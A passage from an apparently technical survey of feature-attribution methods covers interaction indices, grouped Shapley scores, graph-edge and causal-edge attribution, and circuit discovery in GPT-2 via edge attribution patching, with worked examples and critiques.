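| Merged player | $1/(1 + \lvert T \setminus A\rvert)$ if $T$ overlaps $A$, otherwise 0 |
| Cost of removal | 1 if $T$ overlaps $A$, otherwise 0 |
| Value alone | 1 if $T$ lies inside $A$, otherwise 0 |
| Dividend | 1 if $T = A$, otherwise 0 |

The first four scores differ only in how they count the dividends of subsets that contain features from both inside and outside the group, such as {1, 2, 3} when the group is {1, 2}.

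### Interaction indices

An interaction index gives a score to every subset up to a chosen size, called the order. At order 2, every single feature and every pair gets a score. The building block for pairs is the amount by which the presence of one feature changes the marginal gain of the other:

$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = G(S \cup \{i,j\}) - G(S \cup \{i\}) - G(S \cup \{j\}) + G(S).$$

The interaction $\Delta_{ij}$ is positive when features $i$ and $j$ complement each other and negative when they are substitutes. In the three-feature game, $\Delta_{12}$ is 0 when feature 3 is absent and 1 when it is present, so the pair's score depends on how the index averages over these two contexts.

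Linearity, symmetry and dummy extend naturally from single features to groups. So does completeness, which now requires the scores of all the single features and groups to add up to $G(N) - G(\varnothing)$. For single features, only the Shapley value satisfies all four properties, but Tsai and colleagues point out that the properties don't determine a unique answer from order 2 upwards. Three indices obtain a unique answer in different ways.

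The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens extended from pairs to larger groups, satisfies a recursive axiom instead of completeness. Under this axiom, the score of a pair must equal the Shapley value of one feature when the other is always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is always absent. In the three-feature game, feature 1 has a Shapley value of 1/2 when feature 2 is always present and 0 when it is always absent, so the pair scores 1/2.

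The single features keep their ordinary Shapley values, which already add up to the full change in output, so the pair scores are in addition to that total. With three features that are all necessary, each single feature scores 1/3 and each of the three pairs scores 1/2. These scores add up to 2.5, although the output rises by only 1. With ten features that are all necessary, each of the 45 pairs would score 1/9, and the pairs alone would add up to 5.

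*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) restores completeness. It adds an axiom for functions that are nonzero only if every feature in some set $T$ is present. A smaller group inside $T$ must score 0 unless its size equals the chosen order, so groups of that size receive everything that belongs to larger groups. For a pair, the index shuffles the features and computes $\Delta_{ij}$ with only the features that come before both $i$ and $j$ present. Feature 3 comes before both 1 and 2 with probability 1/3, so that pair scores 1/3. The single features score 0, and the three pairs add up to 1.

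Faith-Shap also keeps completeness, but it treats the scores as an approximation of $G$. Adding the scores of all the features and pairs inside a subset should come as close as possible to that subset's value, by a weighted least-squares criterion. With three features, the six subsets that are neither empty nor full have equal weight. Let every single feature score $a$ and every pair $b$. Completeness requires $3a + 3b = 1$. The approximation is $a$ for a single feature and $2a + b$ for two features, and the true value is 0 in both cases, so the task is to minimise

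$$a^2 + (2a + b)^2.$$

The solution is $a = -1/6$ and $b = 1/2$. The total squared error over the six subsets is 1/6, compared with 1/3 for the Shapley–Taylor scores.

The table repeats the calculation for a game in which any one of the three features is enough. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/3 in both games, but the pair scores have opposite signs:

| Index at order 2 | All three needed: single, pair | Any one enough: single, pair |
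|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3, 1/2 | 1/3, −1/2 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0, 1/3 | 1, −2/3 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6, 1/2 | 5/6, −1/2 |

The multilinear extension makes the difference between 1/2 and 1/3 easier to see. For the game in which all three features are necessary, it is $s_1 s_2 s_3$, and its cross derivative with respect to $s_1$ and $s_2$ is $s_3$. The Shapley interaction index averages this derivative evenly along the diagonal, while the Shapley–Taylor index gives more weight to the beginning, when few features are present:

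$$\int_0^1 t\,dt = \frac12 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \int_0^1 2(1-t)\,t\,dt = \frac13.$$

The factor $2(1-t)$ comes from the remainder term of a Taylor series, which is where the index gets its name.

Tsai and colleagues object that the Shapley–Taylor index favours the largest groups too heavily, and regard their own requirement as more natural than the axioms behind the other two. Faith-Shap approximates $G$ better, but its scores are harder to interpret. For example, it gives each single feature −1/6 in a game where adding a feature never lowers the output. A user who saw only the single-feature scores could easily conclude that all three features lower the output.

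### Integrated Directional Gradients

These indices require running the model on many partial inputs. *Integrated Directional Gradients* (Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese, 2021) uses gradients to score nested phrases in a sentence. A language model represents each piece of a word as a list of numbers (768 in the paper's main example), and each number is a feature. The groups are word pieces, words, phrases and the whole sentence, taken from a parse tree, which shows the sentence's grammatical structure.

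For a group $S$, let $z_S$ be the vector of changes from the baseline to the input for the features in $S$, with zeros elsewhere. The method averages the model's slope in that direction along the usual straight line:

$$\mathrm{IDG}(S) = \int_0^1 \nabla f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr) \cdot \frac{z_S}{\lVert z_S\rVert}\,d\alpha.$$

Sikdar and colleagues take the absolute value of this number and divide it by the sum of the absolute values for all groups in the tree and all single features. They call the result the group's dividend. The value of a phrase is the sum of the dividends of everything inside it, so the whole sentence always has a value of 1.

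The method is cheap because the integral is just the sum of the group's IG scores divided by a length:

$$\mathrm{IDG}(S) = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} \mathrm{IG}_i}{\lVert z_S\rVert}.$$

One IG calculation therefore covers every group in the tree. But the same formula shows that these "dividends" say nothing about interactions that the individual IG scores do not already contain. Take the models $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1x_2$, with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1):

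| Model | True dividends of {1}, {2}, {1, 2} | Dividends from Integrated Directional Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 1, 1, 0 | 0.29, 0.29, 0.41 |
| $x_1 x_2$ | 0, 0, 1 | 0.29, 0.29, 0.41 |

The method gives both models the same scores, even though the features do not interact in one and the whole output comes from their interaction in the other.

The main example in the paper is the review "Frenetic but not really funny", which the model XLNet classifies as negative. "Not really funny" has a value of 0.454. "Not" contributes 0.165 and "really funny" contributes 0.289, which add up to the full 0.454, so combining them adds nothing. At every other level of the tree, a phrase exceeds the sum of its parts by at most 0.001, which could be rounding. The phrase scores are therefore practically sums of the word scores, even though negation is the kind of interaction the method should capture.

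The large number of features explains this. Before it is divided by the total, a group's own dividend is at most the Euclidean length of the group's vector of average slopes. The single features in the group contribute the sum of the absolute slopes, which can be almost 28 times that length for a vector of 768 numbers.

Sikdar and colleagues also require a group's score to be at least the sum of its disjoint parts' scores, arguing that combining features can only help. This rules out redundant pairs such as coffee and tea. They evaluated the method by inspecting reviews with negations, such as one describing a nice atmosphere and a disappointing cheeseburger. They rejected tests that delete words because the models were not trained on such inputs, but their own method integrates over blends of the baseline and the sentence, which the models were not trained on either.

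### H-Sets

The groups in a parse tree exist before anyone looks at the model. Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, look for groups of pixels that interact in an image classifier:

1. Outline the objects and parts in the image with Segment Anything.
2. Start from the pixel with the highest IG score inside an outline.
3. Compute the second derivatives $\partial^2 f/\partial x_i\,\partial x_j$ between this pixel and every other pixel, and add pixels for which the derivative exceeds 0.5.
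4. Repeat the search from the added pixels until the set contains 2,000 features or no candidates remain.
5. Build five such sets from different outlines.

Networks with ReLU units have second derivatives of 0 almost everywhere, so the method first replaces these units with a smooth approximation.

Second derivatives at the input can reveal interactions that a dividend misses. For $x_1x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), the cross derivative for the first two features is 1 because feature 3 is present, while the dividend of {1, 2} is 0. However, the threshold keeps only positive derivatives. If the output is 1 whenever at least two of three features are present, the cross derivatives of the multilinear extension at the full input are all $-1$, so this search would find no interaction between the features.

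To score a set, Mehrotra and colleagues sample subsets $T$ of it and add up

$$\int_0^1 \left|\nabla f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr) \cdot \frac{z_T}{\lVert z_T\rVert}\right| d\alpha.$$

They describe this as an estimate of the dividend, but a dividend alternates between adding and subtracting subsets, whereas this sum only adds.

They also state that the scores of all the sets total at most $f(x) - f(x')$, with equality if the sampled subsets cover the whole difference between the input and the baseline. Simple models contradict this. In each row of the table, all the changing features form one set, and the score adds up the integral over every nonempty subset once:

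| Model | Baseline and input | Change in output | Score of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | (0, 0) to (1, 1) | 2 | $1 + 1 + \sqrt2 \approx 3.41$ |
| $x_1 - x_2$ | (0, 0) to (1, 1) | 0 | $1 + 1 + 0 = 2$ |
| $-x_1 - x_2$ | (0, 0) to (1, 1) | −2 | $1 + 1 + \sqrt2 \approx 3.41$ |
| $x_1$ | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The absolute value prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling, and overlapping subsets count the same feature several times. Dividing by the length of $z_T$ also turns a change in output into a slope, which is why the last row gives 1 instead of 0.5. Averaging over the subsets would bring the first row below the limit, but not the other three. The proof of the claim is that the method must underestimate the total because it scores only some of the possible groups, but this reasoning doesn't account for any of these effects.

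The scores may still rank pixels well. Mehrotra and colleagues tested this with ROAD, which replaces the highest-ranked pixels with noisy values interpolated from their neighbours and measures how much the network's accuracy falls. On 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, H-Sets scored 0.34 with VGG16 and IG scored 0.13. With ResNet101, the scores were 0.26 and 0.23. H-Sets had the highest ROAD score in all eight combinations of network and dataset. It took 16 to 46 seconds per ImageNet photograph, while IG took at most 0.25 seconds.

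The contribution of the second derivatives is less clear. When the method started from random pixels instead of those with high IG scores, the ResNet101 score fell to 0.17, below plain IG's. Changing the threshold for second derivatives from 0.1 to 0.8 had little effect on MobileNet's score, which stayed between 0.37 and 0.41. The main comparison also omits XRAI, which uses no second derivatives.

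### How the choice of groups changes the scores

Groups can come from the set function itself, as well as from parse trees and image outlines. Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, find them by splitting the model into parts that do not interact. For the model $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero, every feature has a Shapley value of 1. Shapley Sets gives feature 1 a score of 1 and gives features 2 and 3 a joint score of 2. Sivill and Flach prefer these scores to the Shapley values because setting either feature 2 or feature 3 to 0 lowers the output by 2, whereas setting feature 1 to 0 lowers it by 1.

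Every set of features with a nonzero dividend lies either entirely inside such a group or entirely outside it. The group therefore gets the same score whether we sum its members' Shapley values, compute the Shapley value of the group merged into a single player, measure the drop in value when it is removed, or take its value alone. The disagreement in the opening example does not arise for these groups.

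A drawback is that the groups can be very large. In $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_3x_4$, features 1 and 4 never appear in the same product, but the chain of interactions puts all four features into one group. Most features of an image classifier are probably connected in this way, and a single group containing the whole photograph would explain nothing. The computation is still modest, growing roughly as $n \log n$ with the number of features $n$.

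The groups also depend on the removal rule. Suppose feature 3 always equals feature 2 in the data, and the model computes $x_1 + x_3$. Drawing the removed features from their conditional distribution puts features 2 and 3 in the same group, even though the model ignores feature 2. Replacing the removed features with a fixed baseline puts features 2 and 3 in separate groups.

In lending, people usually group columns by meaning. Chen and colleagues give several reasons to treat such a group as a merged player instead of adding up the scores of its columns. The lender from the earlier example has separate columns for short and long payment delays. One client has only long delays, and the model's output rises from about 0 to about 1 when the model is given either the column for long delays or a third, unrelated column. The Shapley values of the two delay columns add up to 1/2. If the lender replaces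 the column for short delays with the total number of delays, both delay columns are nonzero and carry the same information, and either is enough to raise the output. The sum rises to 2/3, although the client and the predictions are unchanged. The merged player gets 1/2 in both cases.

IG passes this test but fails when the lender replaces a column with a ratio. In an example with total assets and retained earnings, using the ratio of earnings to assets changes the group's summed IG score from 0.58 to 0.49 and its summed Shapley value from 0.66 to 0.50.

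Adding up scores can also make a group's score fall when its risk rises. Chen and colleagues use the model

$$f = \sigma(-10 + 10x_1 + 10x_2 - 10x_3),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. With a baseline of zero, they raise feature 1 from 2 to 4 and leave the other two features at 2. The summed score of the risk features 1 and 2 goes from 1.33 to 1.16 for the Shapley value and from 2.00 to 1.50 for IG. The merged player stays at 1.00.

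The Shapley sum falls because of a subset that splits the group. When only features 1 and 3 are present, feature 3 cancels the effect of feature 1 at its old value but not at its new one. Feature 3's score is therefore less negative, and by completeness the group's scores add up to less. Merging the group into one player rules out this subset, because the group's features are then always present or absent together.

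Merging also has a drawback, because the scores then depend on the choice of grouping. In the opening game, merging features 1 and 2 raises feature 3's score from 1/3 to 1/2, although feature 3 itself has not changed. The Owen value, which Chen and colleagues recommend, then divides the merged player's share among its members, giving scores of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

### Computing interactions at scale

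An image divided into 196 patches has 19,110 pairs of patches and about 1.2 million triples, and the number of all subsets has 60 digits. Computing even one pair's score exactly requires averaging $\Delta_{ij}$ over every subset of the other 194 patches, so computing interactions is only practical with sampling or with assumptions about the set function.

Dhamdhere and colleagues estimate their index by sampling random orders. They also suggest choosing a few features with high Shapley values or IG scores and computing exact interactions among them. This shortcut can discard an important feature. In the earlier example $s_1(s_2 - s_3)$, feature 1 scores 0 although it interacts with both of the others.

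Faith-Shap can make fuller use of each model run because it estimates its scores by regression, so every sampled subset helps to estimate many of them. At order 2, which covers single features and pairs, 50 features have 1,275 scores, but 1,000 features have about half a million.

Sparse recovery assumes that only a few interactions matter and searches for them directly. Suppose the opening game is hidden among 1,000 features, so that the output is 1 only if three particular features are present. Testing every triple would take 166 million runs. Instead, one can keep only the first 500 features, check whether the output is still 1, and continue halving the range that could contain the last of the three features. This search takes about ten runs, and repeating it for the other two features brings the total to about 30.

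Real models have many interactions of different strengths, so the actual algorithms are more elaborate. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse Fourier transform and a decoding method from communications engineering. It handles inputs with around 1,000 features, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) fits an ensemble of decision trees to a language model's outputs on partly masked inputs, then extracts the interactions from the trees. It needs about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX. It relies on the observation that large interactions in language models usually come with smaller ones among the same features. The opening game does not fit this pattern, because its triple has a dividend of 1 while all its pairs have a dividend of 0.

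Whether a set function is sparse depends on the basis used to write it. Let $G$ be 1 if an odd number of 20 features are present and 0 otherwise. All 1,048,575 nonempty subsets then have nonzero dividends, which grow in magnitude from 1 for a single feature to $-2^{19}$ for the full set. In the Fourier basis, which encodes each feature as $\pm1$ instead of 0 or 1, the same function has only two nonzero coefficients.

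Tensor networks compress the set function without requiring most interactions to be zero. The simplest tensor network is a chain in which each feature has two small matrices, one for when it is absent and one for when it is present. Multiplying the matrices that match $S$ along the chain gives $G(S)$. The odd-number function needs only 2 by 2 matrices, with 160 entries in total, instead of a table with over a million values.

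The chain also makes the multilinear extension easy to compute. At the mask $(t, \ldots, t)$, one replaces each feature's two matrices with their weighted average and multiplies as before. For 20 features, ten well-chosen values of $t$ are enough to compute the Shapley values exactly. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) proved in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* that exact Shapley values are tractable for models in this form. An ordinary image classifier is not a chain of small matrices, so a user first has to fit a chain to its outputs. The scores are then exact for the chain but only approximate for the classifier.

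### What a single interaction score cannot represent

Even an exact score may leave out what the user wants to know. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) study a model that outputs 1 if an odd number of its three input bits are 1, and they replace missing bits with fair coin flips. If any bit is missing, the average output is 1/2, so a user learns nothing about the output until all three are present. This set function is a smaller version of the opening game. The triple has a dividend of $+1/2$ or $-1/2$, depending on the input, and every pair has a dividend of 0.

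Their theorem shows that a single score per pair either misses this interaction or wrongly credits it to the pairs themselves: the Shapley–Taylor index and Faith-Shap give every pair 0, while the Shapley interaction index gives each pair $+1/4$ or $-1/4$.

The zeros are correct only at order 3 or higher, where the triple's own score captures the interaction. At order 2, the scores are half as large as in the opening game, so each pair gets $\pm1/6$ from the Shapley–Taylor index and $\pm1/4$ from Faith-Shap. The result also depends on the removal rule. If all three bits are 1 and missing bits become 0 instead of coin flips, every pair has a dividend of $-2$. Aghilar and colleagues say that the theorem is not a universal impossibility result.

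Their proposal is to give each feature three numbers instead of one, based on how much adding it lowers the model's loss in different contexts:

- **Uniqueness** is the smallest gain in any context.
- **Redundancy** is the gain when the feature is alone, minus the smallest gain.
- **Synergy** is the largest gain in any context, minus the gain when the feature is alone.

For the three-bit model, each feature has uniqueness 0, redundancy 0 and synergy 1/2. This describes the situation better than a pair score does, but three numbers per feature also lose information. The table compares three set functions, all of which go from 0 for the empty set to 1 for the full set, and uses gains in $G$ instead of reductions in loss:

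| Set function | Shapley interaction: single, pair | Shapley–Taylor, order 2: single, pair | Faith-Shap, order 2: single, pair | Uniqueness, redundancy, synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature adds 1/3 | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 0, 0 |
| All three needed | 1/3, 1/2 | 0, 1/3 | −1/6, 1/2 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Any two enough | 1/3, 0 | 0, 1/3 | 1/3, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

The Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap give the last function the same scores as the first, which has no interactions. In the last function, two features are complements when the third is absent and substitutes when it is present, and these effects cancel. The Shapley–Taylor index and the three-number profile give these two functions different scores, but they do not distinguish a model that needs all three features from one that needs any two. Aghilar and colleagues also define separate synergy and redundancy scores for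 pairs, which distinguish all three functions by recording the strongest positive and negative interaction in any context.

In the experiments, the new method recovered up to 411 times as much interaction as the pair scores. The theorem does not explain a ratio that large for the Shapley interaction index, since a synergy of 1/2 is only twice a pair score of 1/4. Positive and negative pair scores may have cancelled each other out when the researchers averaged over inputs.

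A test on the language model GPT-2 gives a stronger reason to look at several contexts. The model had to choose which of two names should complete a sentence. The elements were ten attention heads, which move information between words, so Aghilar and colleagues could evaluate all 1,024 subsets. One head raised the loss by 0.235 when it was the only one active but lowered it by 0.783 in its best context, so testing heads one at a time would have missed its contribution.

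On chest X-rays divided into 196 patches, the method could only sample subsets, so the largest and smallest gains it found depend on which contexts the sample included. Its deletion score was 0.269, where lower is better, compared with 0.294 for IG and 0.332 for Grad-CAM. A random heat map also beat Grad-CAM on this test, scoring 0.309, so doing so is weak evidence of the method's quality.

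## Attribution to edges in graphs and networks

The GPT-2 test credited attention heads, which are parts of the network rather than its input. Other methods credit edges, which can be links in a graph that a model receives as data, arrows in a causal diagram, or connections that carry information between parts of a network. The edges then form the ground set, and $G$ again assigns a number to each subset.

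The layout of a graph creates interactions between its edges. If information has to cross edge 1 and then edge 2 to reach the output, neither edge has any value without the other, as in $s_1 s_2$. If the two edges are on separate routes that bring the same information, either is enough, as in $s_1 + s_2 - s_1 s_2$. Most graphs contain both patterns, so a set function on edges is unlikely to be submodular. A subset can also include high-scoring edges that are useless because it contains no route from them to the output.

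### Links between articles

A graph neural network makes predictions from nodes and the edges between them. In a citation network, each node is an article with a list of numbers that describes its text, and each edge is a citation. Each layer combines a node's numbers with those of its neighbours and applies a learned transformation to the result. After three layers, the prediction for an article can depend on articles up to three edges away.

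Axiotis and colleagues applied Greedy PIG to a three-layer graph convolutional network, a common type of graph neural network, that predicts an article's subject. The network takes the links as an adjacency matrix $A$, which has a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if articles $i$ and $j$ are linked and a 0 if not. The mask $s$ has one entry for each 1 in the matrix, and the network runs on $s \odot A$, so the baseline is a graph without links.

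Each link appears twice in the matrix, once in each direction, and the network expects the two entries to match. Greedy PIG therefore averages the gradient with its transpose:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\nabla g(s) + \nabla g(s)^{\top}\bigr).$$

If the slopes for the two directions are 0.3 and 0.1, both become 0.2, and the algorithm selects or rejects the link as a whole.

On the citation datasets Cora, Pubmed and ogbn-arxiv, Greedy PIG removed more than half of the edges with a negligible effect on accuracy. It preserved accuracy better than one-shot IG and two kinds of random selection, one of which favoured edges between articles with few edges. The test used the original network without retraining.

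This is useful for compressing a graph, but it is less informative about how much the network relies on citations. Without any links, the network still receives each article's text. Articles also tend to cite others on the same subject, so many links probably carry the same information. And because the algorithm chose one subset for all articles together, the result does not show which citations mattered for a particular article.

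### Deleting a link changes the others

The network weights the message between linked nodes $i$ and $j$ by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_i + 1)(d_j + 1)}},$$

where $d_i$ is the number of links of node $i$. Deleting a link lowers the degrees of the two nodes at its ends, which gives their remaining links more weight.

In a simple example, a central article has the value 0 and three neighbours with the values 1, 1 and 0, which have no other links. In a single layer without the learned transformation, each link has weight $1/\sqrt{8}$, so the centre receives $2/\sqrt{8} \approx 0.71$. Deleting the link to the neighbour with value 0 raises the weight of the other two to $1/\sqrt{6}$, and the centre then receives about 0.82. The deleted link therefore has a marginal gain of about −0.11, even though it carried a 0, because its presence lowers the weights of the other links.

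Keeping the original weights and only blocking the message would instead give the third link a gain of 0, so the removal rule again changes the set function. Recomputing the weights shows what the network would do if the citation had never existed, while keeping them isolates the information the citation carries.

### Explaining the prediction for one node

To explain a single article's classification, Axiotis and colleagues restrict Greedy PIG to edges that touch nodes it has already reached, so the subgraph grows outwards from the article and stays connected. IG has an advantage over plain marginal gains here. A distant article can affect the prediction only through a chain of links, so the first link may have no marginal gain by itself. IG fades in all the links together, which gives the first link a share of the credit for the articles behind it.

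The Greedy PIG paper illustrates the method with two machine-learning articles, with the selected neighbours that are closely related to each marked by hand. The neighbours Greedy PIG selects look more relevant than randomly selected ones. But two examples labelled by the method's own developers are weak evidence, and a citation can be relevant to a human reader without affecting the neural network's output.

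GNNExplainer, a widely used method from 2019, learns a mask instead of adding edges in rounds. The mask gives every edge near the node a number between 0 and 1, and gradient descent adjusts all the numbers together. The objective rewards a high probability for the predicted class and penalises large masks and numbers far from both 0 and 1. If either of two routes is enough for the prediction, the size penalty favours keeping just one, much as Greedy PIG does. The search can end at a poor mask, and which of two equal routes it keeps may depend on the starting values.

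SubgraphX, from 2021, explores connected subgraphs with a tree search that removes nodes step by step. It scores each candidate by its Shapley value, treating the whole subgraph as a single player alongside the other nodes within reach. It sets the features of absent nodes to zero but leaves the links in place, so the weights do not change. The method must run the network many times because each candidate's Shapley value needs its own sample of subsets.

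A newer method, GraphSHAP-IQ, computes interactions between nodes exactly by using the network's limited reach. It assumes that the final output is a linear function, such as a sum, of the results at individual nodes. Each result depends only on nodes within a few links, so any set of nodes that does not fit inside one such neighbourhood has a dividend of zero.

A ring of 20 nodes has 1,048,575 nonempty subsets, but with one layer each node's result depends on only three nodes, so at most 80 subsets can have a nonzero dividend. With three layers, the limit is 1,280. Considering only these subsets makes exact calculation practical for many molecules. In a citation network, a popular article can have thousands of others within three links, which leaves far too many subsets to calculate. The shortcut also fails if the model ends with a nonlinear step that mixes all the nodes.

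### Direct and indirect effects

In a causal graph, the input features are nodes, and an arrow means that one node influences another. Assigning credit to the arrows can separate a feature's direct effect on the model's output from its effect through other features.

Suppose a lender's model computes a score from work experience and salary, both measured relative to the average applicant:

$$\text{score} = \text{experience} + 3 \times \text{salary}.$$

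Each unit of experience also raises salary by one unit. An applicant has experience 1 and salary 2. One unit of the salary comes from experience and the other from a rare skill. The score is 7. When absent features are set to their average values, the Shapley values are 1 for experience and 6 for salary. These values describe how the model uses its two inputs, but they credit salary with the part of the score that experience caused by raising salary.

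Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, propose giving Shapley-style credit to the three arrows. Activating an arrow means that the node at its end receives the applicant's actual value, while the other arrows from the same node are unaffected. In this example, the credits are as follows:

| Arrow | What changes | Credit |
|---|---|---|
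| Experience → score | The model sees experience 1 | 1 |
| Experience → salary | Expected salary rises from 0 to 1 | 3 |
| Salary → score | The model sees salary 2 instead of 1 | 3 |

A feature's total is the sum of the credits on its outgoing arrows, so experience gets 4 and salary gets 3. The method averages only over orders in which the arrow into salary comes before the arrow out of it. Otherwise, the model would already receive the full salary of 2, so the arrow from experience to salary would add nothing.

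An older method, Shapley Flow, treats credit as flowing along the arrows. The arrow from salary to the score carries 6, which is all the credit that passes through salary, and the direct arrow carries 1. The total is 7 at any cut that separates the sources from the score. Sun and colleagues object that Shapley Flow allows only nodes without incoming arrows to be sources of credit, so it does not isolate salary's own contribution. Adding the rare skill to the diagram as a separate source would answer much of this objection.

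The model in the example is linear, so the order of the arrows hardly matters. Sun and colleagues give a nonlinear example in which $X_1$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $X_2$ is $X_1$ plus another such number, and the output is the larger of $X_1$ and $X_2$. The input to explain is (1, 2). They take the average output to be 0, but $X_2$ is never smaller than $X_1$, so the output always equals $X_2$ and its average is 1. With this correction, the arrow from $X_1$ to $X_2$ gets 4/9, the direct arrow from $X_1$ to the output gets 1/18, and the arrow from $X_2$ to the output gets 1/2.

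Each feature therefore gets 1/2, whereas replacing whole features instead of single arrows would give 1/4 to $X_1$ and 3/4 to $X_2$. The direct arrow gets a little credit because, in the one order where it comes first, fixing $X_1$ at 1 prevents the output from falling below 1 while $X_2$ is still random.

All these scores require a correct causal diagram. If the lender has drawn an arrow from experience to salary but a third factor raises both, the 3 points of indirect credit do not describe an effect of experience.

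### Circuits in a language model

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, consists of attention heads and small networks called multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs. Each component adds its output to a running total that all later components take as input, so every component has an edge to every later one. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 edges. A circuit is a subset of these edges meant to account for the model's behaviour on some task.

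Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, define each task with pairs of similar prompts. In one pair, the clean prompt says that Mary and John went shopping and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name, so that "Mary" and "John" become about equally likely. The measured output $M$ is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John".

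The corrupted prompt provides the baseline. Let $z_u$ be the output of component $u$ during the current run and $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted prompt. With a mask entry $s_e$ for each edge $e$, a later component $v$ receives

$$\sum_{e = (u,v)} \bigl[s_e\, z_u + (1 - s_e)\, z'_u\bigr].$$

$G(S)$ is the value of $M$ on the clean prompt when $s_e$ is 1 for the edges in $S$ and 0 for the others. Corrupting an edge can change the output of later components.

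Replacing the information on one edge and running the model again is called activation patching. It gives that edge's exact effect on an otherwise intact model, but GPT-2 small needs over 32,000 runs per prompt. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate all the effects from two forward runs and one backward run. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), multiplies the difference in activation by the gradient:

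$$\text{EAP}_{(u,v)} = (z_u - z'_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v M(x).$$

Here $\nabla_v M(x)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean prompt $x$. This is the slope of the mask function with respect to $s_e$ when all the entries are 1.

EAP scores do not satisfy completeness. Suppose the only route through a network is a chain of two edges, each of which passes on the value 1 unchanged, and the corrupted value is 0. Each edge gets a score of 1, for a total of 2, although the output changes by only 1. Each score correctly estimates how much the output would change if that edge alone were corrupted.

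EAP is often a poor estimate of activation patching. On a task about completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that activation patching scores explained only 27% of the variation in EAP scores. But on two of three tasks, EAP was better than ACDC at recovering the edges of circuits that human researchers had found. ACDC is an earlier method that repeatedly patches edges and prunes the unimportant ones. Syed and colleagues suggest running EAP first, then ACDC on the edges that remain.

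### Adding integrated gradients

EAP misses an important edge if the output has levelled off at the clean prompt. For example, suppose the value $z$ on an edge is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the output is $\min(z, 1)$. The EAP score is 0, although corrupting the edge lowers the output by 1. IG corrects the same flaw in the plain gradient for input features.

Hanna and colleagues therefore average the gradient over blends of the two prompts. A sentence has no halfway point, but the model converts each word or part of a word into a vector, and the method blends those vectors. With $x$ and $x'$ now standing for the vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts, the new score, called EAP-IG, is

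$$(z_u - z'_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M\Bigl(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Bigr).$$

They use $m = 5$. If the value on the edge in the example rises evenly with the blend, the five points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at two of them and 0 at the other three, so the average gradient is 0.4 and the score is 0.8, close to the true effect of 1.

Averaging also lets researchers score edges by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the intact model's predictions, which works for any task. On the clean prompt, the divergence is at its minimum of 0, so its gradient is 0 and EAP scores every edge 0. The gradient is generally nonzero at the blended prompts. However, researchers often judge circuits by the same divergence, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) observes that using it for attribution optimises directly for the evaluation metric.

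Despite its name, EAP-IG blends the prompts rather than applying IG to the edge mask. Applying IG to the mask would mean raising all its entries from 0 to 1 together on the clean prompt. For the chain of two edges, this would give each edge 1/2, so the scores would add up correctly. Hanna and colleagues tested a similar procedure from the AutoCircuit library, and it found less faithful circuits than EAP-IG on five of six tasks.

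They also tried averaging just two gradients, one at the clean prompt and one at the corrupted prompt. EAP-IG did better than this average on only one task. So most of the benefit may come from taking the gradient somewhere other than the clean prompt, and an accurate integral seems to matter little for finding circuits.

### The case for a straight line between layers

There is a more theoretical reason to use IG inside a network. A layer's activation is a vector, and in many places in a network no set of axes is more natural than another. The score for one direction should therefore not depend on the choice of the other axes, and a direction along which the activation has not changed should get no credit.

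Suppose the activation moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A path that goes right and then up is monotone in these axes. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the endpoints differ along only one axis, but the path moves away along the other and returns. The second axis can then receive credit even though its value is the same at both ends. Only the straight line avoids this for every choice of axes.

Showing that IG is the only suitable method also requires ruling out every method except those that average over monotone paths. The usual argument cites Friedman's theorem for this, so it needs the extra axiom that Lundstrom and colleagues added for models whose output can decrease as an input increases. The premise that no axes are special also fails for single neurons, because a ReLU unit acts on each coordinate separately.

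The choice of baseline remains open. If the baseline is the average activation, a seemingly natural choice, scores do not add up consistently across layers, because a unit's output at its average input can differ from its average output. For example, if an activation is −1 or 1 with equal probability, its average is 0. A ReLU unit maps 0 to 0, but its average output is 1/2. Even with a good baseline, it is debatable why the gradient there should affect the explanation of a very different activation.

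Some researchers also doubt that completeness is desirable. When two components are both necessary, removing either one destroys the whole effect, but completeness hides this by splitting the effect between their scores. The argument for completeness is that scores without a fixed total are hard to compare. Summaries over many prompts usually lose completeness anyway, because positive and negative scores can cancel in an average, and taking the root mean square to prevent this does not preserve the total.

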